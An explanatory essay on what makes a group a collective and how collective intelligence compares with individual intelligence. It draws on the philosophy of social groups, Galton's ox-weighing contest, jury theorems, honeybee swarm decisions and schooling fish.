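# What counts as a collective, and how collective intelligence differs from individual intelligence

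## The question and its terms

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group, as a group, to solve problems or reach goals. Biologists study it in ant colonies, political theorists in assemblies, economists in markets, and computer scientists in teams of AI agents. They disagree about when a set of agents counts as a collective, what to compare its intelligence with, and whether a group must outperform its members to count as collectively intelligent.

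Six people waiting at a bus stop all want the same thing, and they may stand in line and board in turn, but each would be there even if the other five had stayed at home. When six people sail a ship, one steers while others trim the sails or watch for rocks, and what each does makes sense only alongside what the rest are doing. The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre drew a similar distinction in *Critique of Dialectical Reason* (1960). *Sartres serialitet* (Hugoson, 2020) summarises it as the difference between a group, which is oriented by a common interest, and a "series", which is an ordered gathering such as a queue.

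The contrast between collective and individual intelligence combines three questions that are easier to handle separately. One is who belongs to a collective. Being in the right place does not make someone a member. A man sheltering from the rain under the bus-stop roof is not in the queue, and a paying passenger is not in the crew. Wood (2011), in *Detecting and Identifying Collective Phenomena within Movement Data*, gives the example of people pushing through a crowd that is watching a street performer. Ordinary language can also be ambiguous about who the members are. If someone predicts that the whole committee will be dead in five years, they mean the people who sit on it now. If they predict that the whole committee will be female in five years, they probably mean whoever holds the seats by then. Galton and Wood distinguish these as two kinds of collective, one defined by its members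 and the other by a criterion for membership.

Another question is what makes the members of a collective a single thing, since even a complete list of them does not explain why anyone should treat them as one. Wood calls what unites them a "principle of unity", and it varies between groups. The crew has a joint task and a division of labour, while the queue has little more than a shared place and similar individual wants. For *Varieties of groups and the perception of group entitativity* (2000), people in the United States and Poland rated 40 groups on properties such as size, duration and the similarity of members, and on how much each group seemed to be a unit. These ratings are good evidence of how people perceive groups, but people could be wrong about whether a given group really is a unit.

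Suppose a ship's crew brings the ship home through a storm. How intelligent the crew was depends on whom we compare it with, which might be the best sailor aboard, the average sailor, or one sailor with as many hours to think as the whole crew had combined.

### Agents, groups, aggregates and collectives

An agent is a system that uses information about its surroundings to pursue goals. A person, an ant following a scent trail, and a program that compares fares and books a flight are all agents. A group is any two or more agents, whether or not they form a unit, so a queue and a crew are both groups.

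An aggregate is a group whose members do not affect one another; somebody merely counts or combines their results. In the classic example, reported by Francis Galton in 1907, about 800 people independently guessed the weight of an ox, and the median guess was within 1% of the true weight. Boucher, Hallin and colleagues (2023), in *Key defining concepts*, call Galton's report perhaps the most cited early reference in the field.

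A collective is a group that people treat as one thing. What justifies treating it that way is the matter in dispute.

The ox example also shows why it helps to distinguish unity from intelligence. The pooled guess was excellent, but the guessers had little to do with one another. Wood classifies the moons of Jupiter as a collective, in a sense wide enough to include things that are not agents, yet the moons are not intelligent. We therefore cannot safely infer that a group is a unit from evidence that it solves problems well, or the reverse.

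### Sorting collectives

Some authors use "collective" more narrowly. *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* (Casadei, 2023), a survey of the field for computer scientists, describes a collective as a group of largely similar individuals, its members, and distinguishes it from a composite, a structured whole whose components have particular functions. In this sense, a flock of starlings is a collective and a bicycle is a composite. The spokes of a bicycle's wheel are also components of the bicycle, but if one collective is a member of another, its own members are generally not members of the larger one.

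Casadei's table of group-like notions lists an organisation under both headings. A firm, for example, is a composite because the warehouse staff, the payroll office and the board each do something the others do not. But all the people who work there are also employees, and on that description the firm is a plurality of similar members. Wood's *Considering Collectives* takes a similar example from earlier work on parts and wholes. A fleet of ships counts as a collective if each ship is simply a member, and as a "functional complex" if some ships lead and others defend.

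So how an analyst classifies a group depends partly on the description they choose, and choosing another does not change the firm itself. The distinction still serves Casadei's purpose, which is to get researchers to state what kind of group they have in mind, but it is a poor test of whether a group is one thing.

In *A Taxonomy of Collective Phenomena*, Wood and Galton (2009) use a wider notion of a collective and treat similarity of members as one way collectives vary. (This is Antony Galton, a computer scientist at Exeter.) They classify collectives by membership, location, coherence, roles and depth. The examples that follow come from Wood's thesis, which restates the scheme with small revisions.

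Membership covers whether a group's members can change and whether their number can change. A string quartet can replace its players, but with three players it is a trio. Whether it would still be the same quartet after all four original players had left is a separate puzzle, and it is hardest for the view that a group is only its members.

Location covers where the collective is and how it moves. Both can differ from where its members are and how they move. In a Mexican wave, for example, the spectators stay at their seats while the wave travels around the stadium.

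Wood and Galton use "coherence" for what holds a collective together, and this part of their account comes closest to the question of what makes many things one. They trace coherence to either causes or purposes. The stars in a cluster stay together because they attract one another, a cause internal to the cluster. Raindrops fall together because gravity acts on each drop independently of the others. Purposes divide in a similar way. People in a queue, like those at the bus stop, pursue their own separate aims at the same time, while members of a committee, like those on the ship, pursue a shared aim.

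Collectives can differ in whether their members have distinct roles. An orchestra has strings, woodwind, brass and percussion, whereas the trees in a forest have no distinct roles. Collectives can also differ in depth, which concerns whether their members are themselves collectives. The Russell Group, for example, is an association whose members are British universities, and studying at one of them does not make a student a member of the group.

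This scheme is useful for describing collectives but much less useful for deciding which groups count as collectives, because it includes nearly everything. Wood is willing to count the contents of a bag as a collective, though a very arbitrary one, and points out that almost any object is a collective at a fine enough level of detail. A herd consists of animals, an animal of organs, and an organ of cells, so the analyst has to choose a base level before classifying anything. Wood allows that phenomena may have "degrees of collectivity", but the five criteria do not combine into a score.

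Wood later found faults in the scheme too. A string quartet needs two violinists, a viola player and a cellist, which a count of four members doesn't capture. A cockpit crew likewise needs qualified people in particular posts. The classification also changes with the period under study, since a committee occupies a room during a meeting but has no useful location between meetings. For the ship, posts matter more than headcount, because the crew can probably sail on without one deckhand but is in trouble if nobody can steer, however many deckhands it has.

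### Two notions of individual intelligence

Researchers who attribute intelligence to groups have mostly borrowed the idea from two sources in the study of single agents.

Psychologists start from test scores. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that people's results on different mental tasks correlate positively, so someone who does well on one kind tends to do well on others. Spearman called this pattern the "positive manifold", and the g factor, as Boucher and colleagues explain, is the variable that summarises it. The pattern did not have to exist. As the management scholar Thomas Malone (2012) observes in *Collective Intelligence*, people who are good with words might have been worse at mathematics on average.

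The g factor comes from a statistical method called factor analysis. A researcher gives many people many tests, measures how strongly each pair of tests correlates, and then looks for a small number of hidden variables that would account for the correlations. In the simplest model there is one hidden variable. A person's score on a test is their value of that variable multiplied by the test's weight, plus a remainder specific to that test. Tests that correlate strongly with the rest get large weights. If one variable accounts for a good part of the variation in all the scores, the researcher has found a general factor. Casadei describes the factor as a possible explanation of the correlations, and finding it does not establish that a single mechanism in the head produces them.

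Because of how it is derived, the g factor describes differences within a population and cannot be identified from one person's scores alone. Looking for a counterpart in groups therefore requires testing many groups on many tasks. Malone and several collaborators did this when they looked for what researchers now call the c factor.

AI theorists define intelligence by goals. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose definition Casadei quotes, take intelligence to measure "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", an idea they also expressed mathematically. Unlike the psychologist's definition, theirs requires no population of test-takers and does not depend on what the agent is made of. A thermostat would rate very low because it has one goal and one narrow way of reaching it. An ant colony that finds food, defends its nest and moves when the nest floods would rate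 much higher, provided that the colony is an agent.

That proviso matters because Legg and Hutter's notion can be applied only after someone has decided that there is one agent with goals to achieve. The psychologist's notion can apply to any group that will do the tasks, whether or not it is a unit in any deeper sense. Both notions require breadth. A crew that handled one stretch of water superbly but performed badly everywhere else would have a skill, which falls well short of intelligence on either notion.

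### The individual as the model

In *Handbook of Collective Intelligence*, Malone and the computer scientist Michael Bernstein define collective intelligence very broadly as "groups of individuals acting collectively in ways that seem intelligent". The individuals may be people, computational agents or organisations. The group's behaviour is intelligent if it shows such characteristics as perception, learning, judgment or problem solving. Families, armies, countries and companies all qualify, at least some of the time. The definition doesn't require a group to outperform others, and Malone thinks collective stupidity is just as possible.

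The definition takes the single person as its model. Perception, learning, judgment and problem solving are what a textbook on the human mind would cover, and behaviour can "seem" intelligent only to someone who already knows what intelligence looks like, usually from other people. Malone says that for the group tests, the researchers defined intelligence in "essentially the same way" as psychologists define it for individuals. Casadei explicitly treats the collective as a higher-order individual and applies to it what we know of individual intelligence. Casadei thinks this keeps the concept simple and lets many disciplines use it.

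In *All intelligence is collective intelligence*, Falandays, Kaaronen and colleagues (2023) object to Malone and Bernstein's statement that intelligence arises in individual brains and "also" in groups. The "also", they argue, makes the individual the norm and the group a special case. They describe the definition fairly, but whether treating the individual as the norm is a fault depends on whether individuals and groups differ in kind, which a definition cannot settle.

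Other definitions include a comparison, but not all the same one, so a report that a group is collectively intelligent means little unless it names the comparison. Suppose a crew debates its route and settles on a decent course, though not as good a course as the navigator would have chosen alone. Under Malone and Bernstein's definition the crew shows collective intelligence, since it perceived, weighed and decided. It fails the definition that Starr Roxanne Hiltz and Murray Turoff gave in 1978, quoted by Boucher and colleagues, which requires a collective capability "at least as good as or better than any single member". Tadeusz Szuba's definition, one of those that Casadei collects, compares the problems that the members solve together with those that the same members would solve without interacting. Under that definition, the answer depends on how much the crew would have managed separately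 over the whole voyage.

There are five competing views of what a collective is. The simplest is that a group is only its members, so "the crew" is shorthand for the sailors and their relations to one another. Many researchers who study animal groups and complex systems hold instead that interaction makes a collective, because members who affect one another can produce behaviour that none would show alone. Some philosophers go further and count certain groups as agents in their own right, with goals and beliefs that the group itself acts on. Others, including some theoretical biologists, think that being a unit is a matter of degree, so the crew could be more of a unit than the queue but less of one than a single sailor's body. Falandays and colleagues argue that all intelligence is collective, because even one sailor's intelligence comes from the interactions of cells and brain regions.

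## The view that a group is only its members

On the simplest view of groups, a group is just its members. If six sailors are aboard a ship, the crew is those six sailors, not a seventh thing. Horden and López de Sa defended this "plural view" in 2020, and *Social Groups Are Concrete Material Particulars*, by Richardson, sets out what it commits them to. The phrase "the crew" works like "Russell and Whitehead", which refers to two people at once. Philosophers call what such a phrase refers to a "plurality", but the word is only a convenient way to speak of the people, not a name for another object.

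People who hold this view can accept that the sailors divide the work and obey a captain, because those are facts about the sailors and their relations to one another. Likewise, when two people marry, they gain new rights and duties, but there are still only two of them.

This view is appealing largely because it assumes fewer things exist. The US Supreme Court is wherever its justices are, and it meets when enough of them meet under the right rules. It is hard to see what a further object would add if it were always in the same place as the justices and never acted without them.

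### Changing members and shared members

An obvious problem for this view is that groups change members. The Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade in 1973, and Stephen Breyer joined the court in 1994. If the court is just a set of people that includes Breyer, it cannot have decided Roe. *The Chief Supreme Court Justice* (López de Sa, 2007) describes the standard reply, which is that "the Supreme Court" refers at any given time to whoever the justices are then. "The Chief Justice" works the same way, and so does "the committee" when someone predicts that the whole committee will be female in five years.

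This fits ordinary talk well. People can say that the president has lived in the White House since 1800 without believing that one person has lived there the whole time. But it handles changes of membership less well. None of the justices who decided Roe in 1973 was still on the court when it overturned the decision in 2022, so on the plural view no single thing both made the decision and reversed it. Only the offices and the rules for filling them lasted.

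This drawback matters most when there is blame to assign. Lasagni (2022), in *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*, points out that whether a group is the same before and after a change bears on whether today's group is responsible for what it did in the past. If a company poisoned a river forty years ago and everyone who worked there has since left, a plural theorist can't say that the present staff did it, but can say that they took over the company's obligations, much as a new mayor has to honour contracts that the last one signed. That seems a reasonable answer, though it depends on the rules for how obligations pass to new members.

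The rival view, that a group lasts as long as its structure does, also needs care. Lasagni gives the example of the band Florence and the Machine. Fans seem to have regarded it as the same band after the drummer left in 2018, but they probably would not if Florence Welch left. Lasagni's explanation is that a structure can require a particular person in a particular position.

A harder objection concerns two groups with the same members. Gabriel Uzquiano, the philosopher López de Sa is answering, imagines that the Senate appoints all the justices, and nobody else, to a Special Committee on Judicial Ethics. On the plural view, the court and the committee are the same because their members are the same. Yet the court can be in session when the committee is not, and only the court has the power to interpret the constitution. If the court and the committee were the same thing, whatever is true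 of one should be true of the other, so they seem to be two things.

López de Sa replies by applying the argument to a single person, a Chief Justice whom the ethics committee elects as its head. This person presides when the Senate tries a president, but does so as Chief Justice and not as head of the committee. By Uzquiano's reasoning, there should now be two people, or at least two strange "office people" made out of one human being. Nobody believes that, and whatever explains how one person can hold two offices ought to explain how nine people can make up two committees.

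The comparison shows that the puzzle isn't specifically about groups, but López de Sa admits that it doesn't explain it. Horden and López de Sa later tried to give part of an explanation. One of their suggestions is that "the Special Committee is in session" is strictly true whenever the court sits, but misleading because it suggests that the nine members are doing committee business. Richardson doubts that this will cover every case. "The Supreme Court has more powers than the Special Committee" sounds plainly true, but it couldn't be true if the two were the same thing, since nothing can have more powers than itself.

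Richardson nevertheless agrees that there is only one group, and offers a psychological explanation for why there seem to be two. People expect different behaviour from the nine justices depending on whether they think of them as the court or as the committee, and where the expectations conflict, one set dominates. Suppose the justices beat some members of Congress at football. To Richardson, "the Supreme Court won" and "the Special Committee won" then sound equally acceptable, because neither set of expectations concerns football. His evidence is his own intuition about English usage, and much of this debate relies on intuitions of this kind.

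### One whole, or many kinds of group

In *Social Mereology*, Hawley agrees that a group is made up only of people, but thinks they add up to one thing. (Mereology is the theory of parts and wholes.) On this view, a crew is a large, scattered material object, and the sailors are parts of it, as organs are parts of a dog. Hawley thinks this makes it easier to understand how groups act on the physical world. A book group can fill a kitchen and wake a sleeping baby, and the same group can be a source of prestige in the village.

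Changes of membership are no special problem for Hawley, since dogs also replace their cells. Critics object that if Simon Le Bon is part of Duran Duran, and his nose is part of him, then his nose must be part of Duran Duran. Hawley accepts this. It is less absurd than it sounds, since "eighteen" would be a better answer than "none" if somebody asked how many arms the Supreme Court had. Every member of a group is a part of it, but most parts, including the nose, are not members, just as most parts of a dog are not organs. Which parts count as members depends on the particular group and its rules, and Hawley sees no need for metaphysicians to settle it.

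For committees that share all their members, Hawley's preferred reply resembles López de Sa's. In her view, the committees are one object with two roles, just as Boris Johnson was one person when he was both Mayor of London and a member of Parliament.

Whether a group is many things or one whole matters less for collective intelligence than one might expect. Hawley is inclined to think that any objects make up a further object. If so, the queue at a bus stop is a whole, and so is the queue plus the Eiffel Tower. Being a whole in this sense therefore can't distinguish a crew from a queue. Hawley allows that the view could be combined with a stricter theory, on which objects make up a whole only if functions or intentions bind them together. But then the crew's unity would be explained by the functions or intentions, which are the subject of the other views of collectives.

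Epstein (2017), in *What are social groups?*, argues that groups are too varied for one account, or even for a simple division into types. A group of street musicians forms when people start playing together at some spot and ends when they stop for more than a few minutes. By that standard, the same people playing on the same corner on Monday and Tuesday are two groups. A faculty committee at Tufts University replaces some members every year but continues to exist until the faculty disbands it or the college closes. A social class exists as long as the economy has a certain role for people to fill.

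Epstein therefore proposes to describe each kind of group separately, under four headings. The first covers how members make up the group and when it begins, continues and ends. The second covers its other essential features, such as powers and duties. The third covers the facts that put those conditions in place, such as the votes and regulations that set up a committee. The fourth covers nonessential features that matter for understanding the group.

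These examples make it hard to give one rule for when a group survives, but they are less of a problem for the plural view. Epstein intends the four headings to be usable whatever groups turn out to be, and a plural theorist can always say that the Monday and Tuesday musicians are the same people giving two performances. The examples are more of a warning about method, because philosophers who think mainly about courts and psychologists who think mainly about crowds may each be generalising from an unusual sort of group.

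### From what groups are to how to explain them

The plural view is about what groups are, while methodological individualism is about how to explain what they do. Max Weber introduced methodological individualism to the social sciences in *Economy and Society* (1922). According to Heath's *Methodological Individualism*, it requires social scientists to explain social phenomena by individual actions, and those actions by the intentional states that motivate them, such as beliefs and aims. An individualist would explain a bank run by what each depositor feared and did as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* contrasts Weber with Émile Durkheim, who thought social scientists should look for the causes of social facts in earlier social facts.

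Someone can accept the plural view and reject Weber's. They might think that an economy consists only of what people do, and still find it hopeless to explain a recession person by person. *Methodological individualism today* (2012) defends a position of this sort. On that account, social things are composed of what individuals do, but it doesn't follow that one social fact can never explain another.

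Together, the two doctrines suggest a deflationary account of collective intelligence. If there is no crowd apart from the people in it, and their actions must explain whatever it achieves, then "the crowd was intelligent" can only be a statistical summary of individual judgements, just as the crew's average height summarises the heights of its members.

### The ox at Plymouth

The ox-weighing contest that Francis Galton studied is about as good a case as there is for this account. Visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence to write on a card what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. Galton borrowed the cards, discarded 13 as defective or illegible, and had 787 left. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) gave the median guess as 1,207 pounds and the dressed weight as 1,198.

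Both figures were slightly wrong. In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) went back to Galton's working papers and found that the median was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197, so the median was 11 pounds too high. The mean, which Galton published only after a reader of *Nature* asked about it, was 1,197 pounds, the same as the ox's weight.

This result can be explained without supposing that the crowd had a mind. The competitors had no common plan, and each wanted the prize for themselves. Galton explained the care they took by their motives, as Weber recommended. The fee deterred jokers, and the hope of winning made people try. The crowd was only an aggregate, and the mean would have been identical if the same 787 guesses had arrived by post from 787 villages.

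The competence of the individuals probably mattered as well. Galton compared the average competitor to the average voter, but Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that most entrants in such contests were likely to be butchers, farmers or others who worked with cattle. Perry-Coste based this suspicion on similar contests in Cornwall and had not counted the entrants at Plymouth. If the suspicion was right, it supports the individualist view, since a crowd of experts ought to do well.

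### Why the average beats the average guesser

Competence can't fully explain the mean's accuracy, because the individual guesses were not especially close. A quarter were at or below 1,162 pounds, and another quarter were at or above 1,236. The mean was so accurate because the errors fell on both sides of the truth and cancelled. There is an exact formula for how much they cancel.

Let *t* be the true value, *x* any one person's guess, and *m* the mean of all the guesses. Measure each error by its square, so that large errors count for more and errors in opposite directions both count as positive. A person's error has two pieces, the distance from their guess to the mean and the distance from the mean to the truth:

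*x* − *t* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*)

Squaring both sides gives

(*x* − *t*)² = (*x* − *m*)² + 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *t*) + (*m* − *t*)²

Now average this over everybody. The middle term disappears, because *m* − *t* is the same for everyone and the distances *x* − *m* add up to zero, which is what makes *m* the mean. What remains is that the average individual error equals the average of (*x* − *m*)², which measures how widely the guesses spread, plus the squared error of the mean. Call the spread "diversity" and rearrange:

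**crowd error = average individual error − diversity**

Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 125. Their mean is 105, so the crowd's squared error is 25.

| Guess | Squared distance from the truth (100) | Squared distance from the mean (105) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 400 | 625 |
| 110 | 100 | 25 |
| 125 | 625 | 400 |
| Average | 375 | 350 |

The average individual error is 375 and the diversity is 350, and 375 − 350 = 25.

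The same calculation applies to the ox. Wallis reports that the guesses had a standard deviation of 61.895 pounds, so their diversity, which is the square of that, was about 3,831. Since the mean was right to the nearest pound, the average individual squared error was also about 3,831. A typical competitor was off by about 62 pounds, and averaging the guesses cancelled nearly all of that error.

Because diversity can't be negative, the mean is never worse than the average guesser, and it is better whenever people disagree. This holds for any crowd and any question with a numerical answer. The best guesser can still beat the mean, though. If the person who said 80 had said 101, the mean would have been 112, and that person's guess would have been much closer to the right answer than the mean.

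More diversity does not always reduce the crowd's error. If the guess of 80 were 50 instead, the diversity would triple, from 350 to 1,050, but the average individual error would rise from 375 to 1,075, and the crowd's error would still be 25. Diversity helps when it comes without a matching loss of individual accuracy. This is one reason researchers have tested what happens when people see one another's guesses.

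The formula suits the individualist because it is plain algebra. It doesn't assume that the guessers form a unit, and it would work just as well on three guesses by one person. But the comparison with average height now looks too simple. The crew's average height depends only on each sailor's height, while a crowd's gain from averaging depends on whether its members' errors point in different directions, so the statistic is partly about relations between the judgements.

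### Majority votes

The same is true of yes-or-no questions. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved the first jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct, as a jury chooses between guilty and not guilty. The theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and that the votes are independent, so whether one voter is right doesn't affect the probability that another is. If the number of voters is also odd, which prevents ties, then the majority in a group of three or more is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its probability of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

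If three voters are each right 60% of the time, the probability that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, since any of the three could be the one who is wrong. Adding these gives a probability of 0.648 that the majority is right. With 101 such voters, it rises to about 98%. The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding voters lowers that probability further.

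The majority's advantage depends on voters judging independently. If two of the three voters copy the third, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as each voter alone. Real voters read the same newspapers and hear the same witnesses, and Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated". They prove a replacement theorem from premises they consider defensible, and it implies that large groups are fallible but still better than small ones.

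The original jury theorem is hard to repair. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that it is hard to satisfy both of its assumptions at once: that jurors err independently, and that each is competent, meaning more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose a trial includes a forged document that would fool most people. If we consider only trials with exactly that evidence, the jurors' remaining errors may well be independent, but each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, and a bigger jury is almost sure to reach the wrong verdict. If we consider all trials together, the average juror may be competent, but jurors will tend to go wrong in the same trials, so their errors are not independent.

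The theorem supports the individualist in one respect. The group's reliability can be calculated from each voter's chance of being right and how those chances are related, so we don't need a group mind to explain it. But two juries whose members match person for person in competence could still differ in reliability, because the members' chances of being right may be related differently in each jury.

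### Is the combining rule something more?

Someone had to choose how to combine the guesses on the cards at Plymouth into a single figure for what the crowd thought the ox weighed. Galton chose the median on the democratic principle of "one vote one value", reasoning that a majority would reject any other figure as too high or too low. The median was 11 pounds out, while the mean was right. Karl Pearson, in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, argued that the median was a poor choice and that almost any pair of symmetrical percentiles would give a better estimate. For instance, the midpoint between the lower and upper quartiles is 1,199 pounds, an error of two.

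The people and their judgements are the same in all three calculations, yet the crowd's apparent intelligence varies. Calling that intelligence a statistic about individual judgements is therefore incomplete, because it also depends on the rule for combining them, which the judgements don't determine. Even the diversity formula depends on using the mean, since the middle term in its derivation does not generally disappear with the median.

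An individualist can reply that someone has to choose the rule, and that Galton, an individual with reasons, chose this one. This is a fair defence of the claim that individuals explain everything, but it weakens the claim that the *members* do, because Galton came to the cards only after the contest was over. Some of what we call the crowd's wisdom came from whoever decided how to combine the guesses. Still, the rule is not an extra member, and it doesn't turn the competitors into a unit, since anyone can take the mean of any 787 numbers.

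In other groups, the members apply the rule themselves. A jury counts its own votes and acts on the result, and if it votes on several connected questions, its judgements can be inconsistent even though every juror is consistent. In many animal groups, nobody counts the votes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes quorum decisions, in which a group adopts an option once enough individuals support it. Groups can adjust the threshold, and individuals set it higher when good information is available. The rule consists in how the animals respond to one another, so we could not predict what the group will do just from knowing what each animal would have judged alone. A plural theorist can still insist that there are only animals and relations between them, but such a group is no longer an aggregate.

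## The view that interaction makes a collective

Biologists who study swarms and shoals mostly consider them collectives because the animals affect one another, which lets the group do things that none of them could do alone. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, collective intelligence requires members to gather information at least partly independently and process it by interacting. The result must solve a cognitive problem in a way that an isolated individual could not. Salminen (2012), in *Collective Intelligence in Humans*, quotes a nearly identical definition of "swarm intelligence" from Jens Krause and colleagues.

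Independence matters here for the same reason as on a jury, where members who copy one another add nothing. Galton's competitors at Plymouth did not interact, so a strict reading of the definition excludes their contest, however accurate the average was. In practice people are less strict, and the encyclopedia itself treats the contest as early evidence for collective intelligence and lists simple averaging among its mechanisms. The condition about isolated individuals concerns how the group reaches a solution and does not require the solution to be better. According to the encyclopedia, animal groups usually outperform single animals, but human groups don't always outperform single people.

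Engineers have a related definition. Kagan Tumer and David Wolpert surveyed the field in 1999. Casadei calls their work very rich but slightly tilted towards automatic, utility-based approaches. Tumer and Wolpert define a collective intelligence as a large set of interacting computational processes with little or no central control, together with a "world utility", a function that scores everything the whole system might do. For a fleet of delivery drones, the world utility might be the number of parcels delivered per day. No drone needs access to that number. The designer has to give each drone its own goal, chosen so that the fleet delivers many parcels when every drone pursues its goal.

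Both definitions require interaction, but Tumer and Wolpert's does not require success. A drone fleet that loses half its parcels still has a world utility, though a low one. The fleet would also still be a collective if one very fast drone could have done the whole job. The engineer decides what the group is supposed to achieve, and so can state it more easily than a biologist, who has to work out what problem, if any, a shoal of fish is solving.

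A survey by He and colleagues (2019), which Casadei also describes, uses a broader definition. It divides collective intelligence into isolation, collaboration and feedback. In isolation, the members work separately and someone combines their results, as at Plymouth. In collaboration, the members interact. In feedback, the members receive the group's combined result and can then act differently, as when people see a restaurant's average rating before adding their own. The isolation type is an aggregate, which the biologists' definition, read strictly, excludes.

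### How a honeybee swarm chooses a nest site

When a honeybee colony splits in spring, the old queen leaves with thousands of other bees. They cluster nearby, usually on a branch, and have to find a new home within hours or days. Most never visit a candidate site, and most of those that do visit only one. Yet swarms consistently agree on the best site, according to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective*, a review that compares animal groups with human teams. Since hardly any bee has seen two sites, the comparison between them has to happen outside the individual bee.

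A scout bee that finds a promising hole flies back to the cluster and performs a waggle dance, which tells other bees where the site is. The better the site seems to the scout, the more intensely it dances. Bees that follow the dance may fly out and look, and they join in the dancing only if they find the site suitable. These recruits are partly independent because they learn from another bee where to look but inspect the site themselves.

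*The neglected bee trees*, a study of wild colonies in German beech forests, explains that each bee stops dancing after a while, however good its site is. A site therefore keeps its support only if its dancers recruit replacements before they stop. Suppose ten bees dance for each of two sites, and each dancer recruits 1.5 new dancers for the good site but only 0.8 for the poor one. After three rounds of replacement, the good site has about 34 dancers and the poor one has 5. The swarm has in effect abandoned the poor site, although no bee rejected it in favour of the other.

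Two sites of similar quality are harder, since neither pulls ahead this way. Here bees use a stop signal. A bee committed to one site may give the signal to a scout that is dancing for another, and a scout that receives several goes back to being uncommitted. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* gives a model of the whole process. For two equally good sites, let *A* and *B* be the shares of bees committed to each, and *U* the share still uncommitted. Then

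change in *A* = γ*U* − α*A* + ρ*UA* − β*AB*

The terms stand for bees that discover the site themselves, bees that lose interest, bees that dancers recruit, and bees that stop signals remove. The equation for *B* is the same with *A* and *B* exchanged. Subtracting one from the other gives

change in (*A* − *B*) = (ρ*U* − α)(*A* − *B*)

so a lead grows only if ρ*U* is greater than α. Without stop signals, that fails in exactly the situation where the swarm needs it. When the two camps are level and steady, each camp's gains and losses balance, so γ*U* + (ρ*U* − α)*A* = 0. Because γ*U* is positive, ρ*U* − α has to be negative, and any small lead shrinks back to a tie.

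Stop signals drop out of the equation for the lead, since both camps lose the same number of bees to them. They affect the lead indirectly, by keeping *U* large. If 40 bees favour one site and 30 the other, and stop signals remove 10 from each, 30 and 20 remain. The 20 freed bees can now be recruited again, and if they join in proportion to the size of the camps, 12 go to the larger and 8 to the smaller. The camps then have 42 and 28 bees, so the lead has grown from 10 to 14. This fits the statement in *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* that stop signals prevent deadlock when two options are of similar quality.

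The process ends with a quorum, when scouts settle on a site where they see enough other scouts. They then return to the cluster, run over the other bees and make short rising pulses of sound called piping. Next, as *Initiation of Absconding-Swarm Emigration in the Social Wasp Polybia occidentalis* describes, excited bees push through the cluster in zigzags, occasionally buzzing their wings, which sets off the departure. The swarm is in the air within minutes, and scouts show the way by streaking through it towards the new nest.

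*Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* describes a similar process in ants of the genus *Temnothorax*. A scout leads one nestmate at a time to a site it has found, and it waits longer before doing so if the site is poor. When enough ants are leading others to the same site, they switch to carrying nestmates there, which is faster. The scouts' delay serves roughly the same purpose as dance intensity in bees, and in both cases the colony compares sites through the rates of recruitment to them.

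This is good evidence that interaction can contribute to cognition, but weaker evidence that interaction alone is sufficient for it. Each scout still judges the site it visits, and dancing would not help if scouts could not tell a dry hollow from a wet one.

### Fish that find shade

Golden shiners, a small schooling fish that prefers the dark, seem to manage without any such judgement. In *Emergent Sensing of Complex Environments by Mobile Animal Groups* (2013), Berdahl, Torney and colleagues put shiners in a tank in groups of 1 to 256 and projected a moving pattern of light onto it. The pattern was bright at the edges and darkened towards a centre, with small dark patches that drifted at random. Single fish swam almost at random, according to National Geographic's *The real wisdom of the crowds* (2013). Larger groups followed the shade well, and they improved steeply once they covered a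 large enough area.

Averaging does not seem to explain how the shiners found the dark. Since 1964 biologists have explained some group migrations by the "many wrongs" principle, which holds that each animal has a rough idea of the right direction and that the errors cancel when the animals travel together. This would require each fish to have some idea of where the dark is, and the tracking suggested that shiners don't. They swam faster in bright places and slower in dark ones, but on their own they did not reliably turn towards the dark. *Collective Sensing*, published by lead researcher Iain Couzin's department at the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior, adds that individual fish were largely unable to detect the light gradient, whatever the size of their group.

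A single fish has difficulty following a light gradient because a gradient is a difference between places, and the fish responds only to the brightness where it is. A shoal covers many places at once, so when one edge enters a shadow, only the fish there slow down. The rest keep swimming fast but stay close to their neighbours, so the whole shoal turns towards the slow side, as a rowing boat turns when the oars on one side drag. Once in the dark, all the fish slow down and bunch together. If the shadow moves off, they speed up again and leave.

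This is about the clearest case for the interaction view. The fish had no individual estimates of direction to average, so the explanation of the ox contest does not apply here, and even the spacing between the fish is part of the mechanism.

In *Collective gradient sensing in fish schools*, Puckett, Pokhrel and Giannini (2018) tested shiners and an unrelated species, the rummy-nose tetra, in groups of 16, 32, 64 and 128. They ran five five-minute trials for each species and size. They scored each group by dividing the average darkness its members experienced by the darkness the same paths would have given if the light had stayed at its average over time. A score of 1 means no tracking. Shiners' accelerations again followed their neighbours more than the light, but this time larger groups did no better than smaller ones.

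Puckett and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect. The dark spot was a fixed size and their shiners were slightly longer than the earlier ones (5.3 centimetres against 4.9), so a big shoal did not fit inside the spot, and the groups of 128 were already doing about as well as they could. That seems plausible. They tested no group smaller than 16, so their result does not bear on the original contrast between a shoal and a lone fish.

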